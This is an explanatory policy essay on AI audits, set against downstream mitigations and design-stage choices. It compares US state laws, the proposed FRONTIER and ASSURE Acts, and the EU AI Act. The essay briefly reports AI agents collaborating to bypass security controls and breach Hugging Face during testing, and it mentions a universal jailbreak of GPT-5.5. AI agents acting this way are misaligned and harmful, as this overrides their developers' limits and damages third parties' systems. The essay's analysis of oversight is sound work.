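# Are AI audits enough? Audits, application-specific mitigations and design-stage intervention in AI policy

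## What is an AI audit, and what would make audits sufficient?

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, and is meant to hold someone accountable. Auditors have examined hiring software, facial recognition, recommendation feeds and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois statute that requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) to retain an outside auditor every year. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California has created a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that a state recognises to assess AI systems. People who study audits disagree about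 how much audits can achieve alone, and how much depends on measures at the point of use and on choices during design.

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces AI audits to several older practices. Financial audits took their modern shape in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety audits grew out of nineteenth-century factories, where unions wanted checks on whether employers followed the law and their own policies. In social science, an audit is a field experiment that can expose discrimination. In one, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious CVs that differed in the applicant's name, and CVs with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to draw a callback than those with black-sounding names. Accountants audit largely to reassure, while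 many social scientists audit to expose an injustice. AI auditing has inherited both purposes, which sometimes conflict.

### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certifications

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit by four conditions. The assessors must be independent of the engineers who built the system, although they may work for the same company. They must examine a particular target, such as a product, model or dataset, rather than a hypothetical algorithm. They must compare the target with stated expectations, which may be a legal threshold or a looser set of principles. Finally, the audit must aim at accountability, meaning that its results should inform a judgement with consequences. Many academic papers on fairness fail this last condition because they measure something without connecting it to any decision.

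An evaluation is a test or measurement of what a model or system does, and an audit judges the result against a standard. For example, if someone runs a few thousand CVs through a tool that ranks job applicants and finds that it passes 50 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women, they have evaluated the tool. An auditor then compares the result with a standard such as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 0.7, so the tool fails, and the auditor reports the failure to someone who can act on it. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes much the same distinction, treating the evaluation as the test that auditors run during an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail,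 because people who rely on the audit have to know what to do next.

Impact assessments and certifications serve different purposes. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023), defines an impact assessment as a study of a system's consequences for people, communities or the environment. For the hiring tool, an assessor might ask whether disabled applicants have stopped applying, which testing on CVs would not reveal. In a certification, an independent body states that a system has met criteria the body published beforehand. A certificate can help an employer choose between vendors, but it gives a community no way to contest whether the tool is desirable. Data & Society concludes that each practice has a role and that none can fill every role.

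In practice, people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) notes in *Assessing AI*. International standards reserve "audit" for assessing processes and "evaluation" for assessing products, a distinction the scientific literature often overlooks, according to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024). *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" because "audit" suggests something punitive that happens after the fact. Mökander points out that without a shared idea of what an audit involves, outsiders cannot easily check a company's claim that its system has passed one.

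### Who audits

Writers on AI audits usually sort auditors into first, second and third parties. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, gives examples of each in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023). In a first-party audit, a company's own staff review its products. Twitter had an ethics and accountability team that did this, but it disappeared after Elon Musk took over the company. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor such as Deloitte or PwC. Journalists, researchers and others with no contract with the company conduct third-party audits. One of these, *Gender Shades* (2018), showed that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs worked significantly better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

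Definitions of a third-party auditor differ on whether the audited company may hire the auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) rules out any contractual relationship between a third-party auditor and the system's developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also excludes anyone the audited organisation hires, but it includes regulators. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) counts an ostensibly independent body that a company engages for an audit as a third party, and uses "second party" for a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency that checks software it is buying. Its example of a third party is Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

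The definition matters because the Illinois statute requires the developer to retain a "third party" auditor, which the strict definition would class as a second-party audit. A workable compromise is to count an auditor as third-party if it is not the developer, the deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use on real people or tasks), or a contractual partner with a stake in the system. Being paid for the audit would not automatically disqualify an auditor, though it is an obvious reason for suspicion.

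### What auditors examine

An auditor can examine a model, an application or an organisation. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes auditing all three and argues that audits of each must inform audits of the others.

A model audit examines a model's capabilities and limitations before anyone adapts it to a particular use. For example, Steed and Caliskan tested an open-source image-generation model for bias. An application audit examines a finished product in its setting, including its legal compliance and its effects over time, as Radiya-Dixit's 2022 audit of live facial recognition in London policing did. An organisation audit, or governance audit, examines the developer's procedures, incentives and lines of responsibility. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, piloted an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside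 a company with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes it as the first of its kind.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent the full system. The paper compares this unfavourably with aviation, where auditors must gather evidence at the level where a fault would occur, which means testing the whole system for whole-system faults. Its cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. Examining each component separately might not have exposed that combination.

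### Mitigations and design choices

An audit produces a judgement, and somebody else has to turn the judgement into a change. Two other kinds of measure change things directly.

An application-specific mitigation, also called a downstream mitigation, is a measure tailored to a particular use of AI and taken where the AI is used or where its effects occur. An employer might have a recruiter read every application that the hiring tool rejects. A bank might delay unusual transfers to protect customers from AI-written scams, whichever model wrote them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) strongly advocate auditing but also expect to need such measures. They write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that managing the risks effectively will likely take a layered approach, with sector-specific risk management and assessments of each deployment alongside audits of the developers.

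A design-stage intervention is a choice or rule that shapes a system before it is finished, including a decision not to build it. The makers of the hiring tool could decline to train it on a firm's past hiring decisions, or could drop a plan to score candidates' facial expressions. Timing matters, and Data & Society gives the example of privacy impact assessments, which critics expect to come too late to alter the design because an organisation may carry them out at any point before launch. The AI Now Institute, drawing on the critics Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, also asks whether the system would be just even if it did its task perfectly. Performance testing cannot settle that question at any stage.

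The categories overlap in practice. An auditor can check whether the recruiter actually reads the rejected applications, and can start work while engineers are still designing the tool.

### What "sufficient" would mean

A fair test of sufficiency is whether audits alone would keep harm to a level people are prepared to accept. They need not prevent all harm. Mökander notes that food safety audits reduce the risk of incidents without eliminating it, and people still consider them useful. The acceptable level depends on the kind of harm. Preventing half of a hiring tool's unfair rejections would be a real gain, but nobody would consider it enough to prevent half of all catastrophes. The public may also assume that an audit guarantees more than it does, a difference that writers on financial auditing call the expectation gap.

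For an audit to prevent a particular harm, five things have to go right.

1. **The standard covers the harm.** An auditor who checks the hiring tool for sex discrimination alone will not report that it screens out older applicants. Brundage and colleagues make a related point about developers' own claims: if a company promises only trivial things, verifying its promises achieves little.
2. **The auditor gets to look.** Most outside evaluators of frontier AI have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.
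3. **The test detects the harm.** Tests that look only at a model's outputs can miss risks, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports, and a correct finding can go out of date within days or weeks when the developer changes the system.
4. **Someone responds.** Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of AI audits led to the accountability their authors wanted.
5. **The response works.** A fix may fail, or may break something else, which is why *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the verifying body retest a system after the company has corrected it.

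Suppose each of these five links holds for 80 percent of harms. Audits would then prevent 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of harms. The 80 percent figure is invented to show that fairly good performance at every step can still produce a mediocre result. Perfecting one link while the other four stay at 80 percent raises the total only to 41 percent. To prevent 90 percent of harms, every link would have to hold about 98 percent of the time. The total also can't exceed the rate for the weakest link, so if auditors gain access in only 30 percent of the cases that matter, audits will prevent at most 30 percent of the harms, however good the tests are.

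The multiplication assumes that a failure at one link doesn't change the chance of failure at another, which may well be false. A company that refuses access is probably also inclined to ignore findings. If all five links failed on exactly the same harms, audits would prevent 80 percent of harms on the same figures. If each link failed on a different fifth of the harms, audits would prevent none. Clustered failures mean that audits prevent more harms overall, but they leave the remaining harm with the least cooperative companies. Repeating an audit fixes only some kinds of failure. A second audit may catch what the first missed by chance, but if the standard omits a harm, every audit against that standard will miss it.

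The chain also leaves out deterrence, which can prevent harm before any audit takes place. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger mitigations earlier. If this expectation alone prevented 30 of every 100 harms (another invented figure), the five links would stop about 23 of the remaining 70, for a total of 53 instead of 33. A fair assessment of audits has to include that large improvement. But deterrence depends on the same links. A company has little reason to fear an auditor who lacks access or whose findings nobody acts on, and it will prepare mainly for what the standard covers.

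### Three positions

The case for making audits the main instrument is that independent experts with deep access can check safety claims that the public cannot, and that fixing a problem at the developer improves every product built on its models. Brundage and colleagues supply much of this case for frontier AI, but say that auditing complements regulation and companies' own safety work rather than replacing them.

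Bogen and others argue that no single set of auditors, scope of inquiry or degree of independence can meet all the goals people have for assessing AI. They want audits to operate alongside research, harm mitigation and enforcement.

The AI Now Institute considers the focus on audits a distraction, because companies can absorb procedural checks as a cost of doing business while legislators neglect clear rules that would restrict a practice outright. On this view, audits may even do harm by giving the industry legitimacy and weakening the demand for regulation.

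## What do legislators expect audits to do?

Legislators have given AI audits at least five purposes: to inform the public or a regulator, to check that a company obeys a rule, to determine whether a model may be sold, to limit a company's liability in court, and to reassure people. Bills seldom state the purpose outright, but readers can usually infer it from the operative clauses, which specify whom the auditor examines, against what standard and how often, who reads the report, and what happens if the findings are bad. Judging by these clauses, American states have so far used audits of frontier AI mainly to gather information and check compliance. Several pending bills would also let a government stop a model, and EU law makes some assessments a condition of sale.

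The frontier AI laws came after audit mandates for narrower subjects, notably New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act on large online platforms. None of the audits required by the frontier AI laws has begun yet.

### Illinois: checking a company against its own plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first US statute to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, found no similar requirement in California or New York law. From January 2028, a developer must hire a third-party auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and its corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million the year before.

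The auditor's task is narrower than judging whether a developer's models are safe. Each of these developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, such as how the company secures its unreleased models and what it does after an incident. Another topic is the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, which the Act lets the developer set. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and recommends improvements. A company that sets lax thresholds and keeps to them should therefore get a clean report.

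Legislators also focus on a narrow set of harms. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring model that turned away a million applicants would fall well outside this definition.

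The Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but that duty is in a different section from the one the auditor checks. Read literally, the Act does not require the auditor to check whether developers reported their incidents. This may be an oversight, because another clause, which lets developers follow an equivalent federal law instead, is written as if a federal audit would cover incident reporting.

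The Act requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may forbid copying or insist that the auditor read documents on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act permits redactions there too, so the auditor may know more than the state that ordered the audit.

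The Act does not oblige the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. If a developer breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and the auditor's report could supply the evidence. These maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for a larger company. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so a company that has fallen short of its promises could weaken them. Doing so publicly would be embarrassing, and the Act relies heavily on that kind of pressure.

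### Two laws that lost their audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose many of the same duties without requiring an audit. Earlier drafts of both bills required one, but legislators removed the requirement before enactment. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the result as generally a system in which developers assess and disclose their own handling of risk. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none were involved.

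There is a respectable case for requiring only disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with mandatory transparency, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI. Disclosure also costs little and gives journalists and rival companies something to check.

The events of summer 2026 exposed the weakness of this approach. In the best-known incident, a lawyer told Newsweek, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to get around security controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).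 Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from voluntary company disclosures. The Illinois Act has a similar gap, because it requires a report of a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, or if the incident meets another of the Act's definitions.

### California: rules for auditors, and the remains of a liability shield

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires a company to have an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. SB 813 expressly disclaims any such duty. Its final text, which the bill-tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent verification organizations. These organizations may charge the companies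 they assess market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each must report to the state every year, but only on its own methods, governance and funding. The law gives the state no right to see what an organization found at any company.

Protection from liability was once the main attraction of California's SB 813. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version in which certification might have protected developers in civil suits over harm from their models. A company would then have had a financial reason to seek an audit voluntarily, and an equally strong reason to seek a lenient one. Another draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a state commission to set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for best practice. Later versions of the bill omitted both the liability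 protection and the commission.

A small part of the protection survived. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore cite its audit as a sign that it took care, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor or irrelevant. The clause does not mention whether the company passed, so a claimant could presumably cite bad findings too. Under the law, failing to meet one of the standards also does not by itself make a company liable. None of this makes a company immune from liability, but one that expects lawsuits might still pay for an audit to have the evidence.

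The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI rules must first join a state registry. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which it has an interest that would impair its judgement. It gives its report to the company. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case for enforcement.

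At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the state to convene working groups and identify standards before it recognises anyone. The objection applies more strongly to Illinois, whose auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" in a field that has few. The Illinois audits also start a year before California's registry has to open.

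An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), called the California laws a first step toward the infrastructure for later audit requirements. That seems right. Virginia has taken an even smaller step. Its legislators directed a commission to study how the state might license AI auditors, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

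### Bills that would let a government stop a model

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. The bill would require a yearly compliance audit of any developer that, over the previous 36 months, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework, but under the federal bill a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for every framework. A company therefore could not pass by writing a framework that commits it to very little.

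Developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization for continuing assessment. The organization would assess whether the company follows its plan and whether its safeguards are adequate. The bill calls a safeguard adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

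That standard is more demanding than the Illinois one, but it is also strange. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm (the figures are invented). If "outweigh" means comparing expected values, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model passes. At a 3 percent chance, the expected harm is $150 billion and it fails. The verdict would depend on whether an assessor can tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult even to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

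Under the bill, an organization applying for a licence to verify AI models would have to propose a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer carried it out. The organization would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This would give the organization a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

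The government would still decide whether to stop a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that an assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. Violating such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Less urgent violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Inadequate safeguards would not be grounds for a suspension or restriction unless a catastrophe was imminent.

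Two other features of the bill affect how much the audits could accomplish. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill as drafted would not cover those models. The bill would also bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to the summary, this clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate deployers and particular uses of AI. Newsweek reports that a separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years.

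OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously supported a federal mandate of this kind. Politico published Anthropic's own draft in October 2026. Under that draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The court requirement matters in an emergency, because the government would have to prove its case before acting, whereas the Secretary could act on a preliminary finding and defend it afterwards.

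The White House seems to have moved towards controlling model releases without a statute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the text, and outsiders could not determine which models it covered, what the standard for approval was, or what role, if any, an independent assessor had. Whatever its effect on safety, such an arrangement cannot inform the public as an audit does.

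California's ASSURE Act, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would go furthest in putting outsiders inside companies. It would amend SB 53 to require embedded evaluators at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign the evaluators, whereas in Illinois the company chooses its own auditor. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. California's emergency services office could issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one. The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

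### The EU: assessment before sale

The EU's AI Act requires developers to complete a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk system. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. "High-risk" covers listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

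In most of the listed uses, the developer assesses its own system, with no outside examiner. A company selling a hiring tool would check its own quality management and technical documentation, declare that the tool conforms, and attach the CE mark, the label that permits sale across the EU. For biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, the developer may assess itself only if it has fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to do such assessments. AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

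So although no high-risk system may go on sale without an assessment, the developer often decides whether its own system passes. But national authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a system off the market. When a notified body does the assessment, it can refuse the certificate the developer needs. Certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

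The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

General-purpose models come under different rules, which the EU's code of practice for such models spells out. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories commit to testing any of their models that pose systemic risks, roughly the most capable ones, and to having qualified independent evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer searched in good time but found no qualified evaluator. Developers send the results to the European Commission's AI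 Office in a report on the model. A bad result does not automatically halt a release, but the Commission can demand changes, restrict a model or impose fines under the Act.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who undergoes it | Against what | How often | Who sees the report | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (law) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Duties on frameworks and transparency, including the company's own plan | Yearly from 2028 | Public and state officials, with redactions | No duty to fix; possible fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
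| California SB 813 (law) | Companies that volunteer | Standards due by 2028 | No set interval | No right of access for the state or public | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 (law) | No company has to; auditors must register from 2029 | State AI law | No set interval | The audited company | Nothing for the company |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (laws) | Nobody | No audit | No audit | No audit | No audit |
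| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Own framework, above a federal minimum | Yearly | Public, with redactions; federal and participating state officials | Fines of up to $1 million a day for violations |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Developers spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Continuing | Federal and participating state officials | Corrective action; referral within 72 hours if the danger is imminent |
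| ASSURE Act (bill) | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research | New safety requirements | Continuing, from inside the company | Not settled in the sponsor's summary | State emergency orders in the case of an incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law) | Developers, often by self-assessment | The Act's technical requirements | Before sale and after major changes | Authorities on request | No lawful sale until the developer corrects the fault |
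| EU code for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Signatories with the most capable models | Systemic risks | For each model, with exceptions | The AI Office | Possible changes, restrictions or fines from the Commission |

### The expectation gap

Writers on financial auditing have discussed the expectation gap since the 1970s. When auditors approve a company's accounts, they give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. They do not guarantee that the company is free of fraud or will survive the year. If the company collapses a month later, investors feel deceived, even if the auditor met the standards.

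In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that the gap between what people expect of audits and what audits can do helps keep auditing popular. He had watched Britain extend audits from company accounts to other areas, including hospitals and universities. Auditors can't inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its systems for controlling that work, which Power called the control of control. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. The audit reassures the public, although the auditor may have learned little about the work itself. After a scandal, people blame the auditor and call for more or better audits, but seldom ask whether any audit could have done what they expected.

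The Illinois audit fits the description closely, since the auditor must assess internal controls but need not test a model. This approach may still be reasonable. Catastrophes are too rare for their number to show whether a company's protections work, but an auditor can establish whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether anyone had the authority to delay a release. Power's criticism applies when the public hears that an auditor has found the model safe.

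The accounting researcher Brenda Porter (1993) divided the gap into parts that call for different remedies. Some comes from unreasonable expectations, where people want what no auditor could deliver. Some comes from deficient standards, where auditors could reasonably do more but no rule requires it. The rest comes from auditors who fall short of the existing rules. Expecting an AI audit to rule out disaster is unreasonable, and the remedy is plainer language. Expecting an auditor to say whether a company's safety plan is any good seems reasonable, and legislators could close that part by changing the standard, as the FRONTIER Act attempts for the largest developers. Nobody can know how well auditors will follow the rules until the mandatory audits start.

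Some of the publicity around these laws encourages the first mistake. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, refers to audits of models, but the statute requires audits of compliance. The Transparency Coalition predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, whose work it says assures markets that the quarterly reports of Apple and IBM are true. Accountants themselves claim less than that. The coalition cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts, as proof that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen collapsed after the fraud, and its collapse did not give Enron's investors their money back.

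Obernolte promises more than any other sponsor, saying that the FRONTIER Act "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk" in a statement quoted by Ripon Advance in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His bill has the strongest mechanisms of any federal proposal with a public text, but it allows catastrophic risk when the benefits outweigh it. His cosponsor Scott Peters more modestly called it a targeted bill with uniform standards for transparency and safety in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office.

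The governors fall in between. StateScoop reports that Pritzker said states have a responsibility to protect their people from the dangers of AI. He described a duty without promising a result, but a listener could easily assume that the Illinois Act covers more dangers than it does. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, spoke of the need for "meaningful safeguards to protect the public" when he signed two laws that let every developer in the state decline an audit. He also said that the federal government must set national rules, which suggests he did not think the laws were enough.

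Bauer-Kahan's claims for the ASSURE Act match what the bill does. Her office argues that public accountability cannot depend on companies' willingness to share information, and under the bill the state assigns the evaluators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of her earlier bill, is more explicit about reassurance, describing third-party audits as a way to "sow trust". Trust is a reasonable goal for an audit if the audit gives people grounds for it. SB 813 takes a small precaution against misplaced trust by requiring the state to post a prominent notice that publishing its criteria does not amount to endorsing any AI system.

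## What is the best case for making audits the main instrument?

The case for relying mainly on audits is strongest for frontier AI. The facts that matter for safety are often confidential, and it takes an expert to interpret them. Developers have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves, and governments have too few specialists to assess them. A few developers supply the models behind a great many products, so auditing those developers helps the users of all those products. Some of the riskiest systems also stay inside the company that built them, where no outside deployer can add safeguards.

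Brundage and colleagues make most of this argument and offer the most detailed plan for acting on it. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes and pilots frontier AI audits, so he has inside knowledge and a professional stake in auditing.

### Secrecy, self-assessment and government capacity

Publishing everything would settle many disputes about safety, but it would also create dangers. Developers already withhold some details of how people might misuse their models to make chemical or biological weapons, because those details could help an attacker. They also guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Even published results can be hard to interpret, since a reader who sees that a model failed a hacking test also needs to know how hard the testers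 tried to make it succeed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

The incidents of summer 2026, which involved research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, strengthened this argument. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, notes that outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened, so a company with more to hide could have stayed silent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a comparison with tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must verify companies' claims.

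Developers have reasons to assess their own models leniently, even when nobody intends to deceive. They want to release their models before competitors do, so managers may press a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a release early. Close colleagues can also talk one another out of their doubts. The market may make this worse. If customers can't tell thorough safety work from a good press release, the careful developer bears the cost and gets little reward. Complaints about self-assessment are now familiar, and Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) makes one in its title.

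When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, the public had to take the company's word that it had fixed a serious fault found by outside experts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

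But those outsiders worked for a government, which complicates the argument for private auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. They still doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model. Private auditors can pay higher salaries. Spreading the work among several organisations would also make it harder for a government to use an inspection against a company it dislikes.

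This is the weakest premise in the case. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The EU has brought in outside expertise by appointing 60 independent experts to a panel that can trigger a European Commission investigation (TNW, 2026). Government assessors would still need enough staff. Under a proposed framework that the institute reviewed, a developer could release its model if federal testers missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly delay releases.

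### Checking the supplier

The upstream argument for audits is that a check on a model reaches every application built on it. A bank's chatbot, a school's tutoring program and a hospital's note-taking tool may all run on the same model, so if an auditor finds a fault and the developer corrects it, all three improve. The bank could not have retrained the model itself, and might never have found the fault. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of the bank would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model.

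An audit is also cheap for each business that relies on it. The paper very loosely estimates that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If 1,000 businesses built products on the audited model, even the higher figure would come to $600 each, far less than separate investigations would cost. Auditors who visit several developers can also compare their practices and pass on useful safeguards.

Another argument for audits concerns internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and warn that companies may hold back releases to gain a competitive advantage. When a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, there is no bank or hospital to limit what the model can do and no customer to notice that something is wrong. The paper found that governance of this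 kind of use appeared to be absent.

The Hugging Face breach showed that the danger is real. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried it out during safety testing, before release. An audit that began with the finished product would have come too late to prevent it, as would any safeguard a deployer might have added, although Hugging Face, like any target of an attack, could still defend its own systems.

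### Auditing whole companies

Under the plan proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover broader social changes, such as economic upheaval or the gradual loss of human skills.

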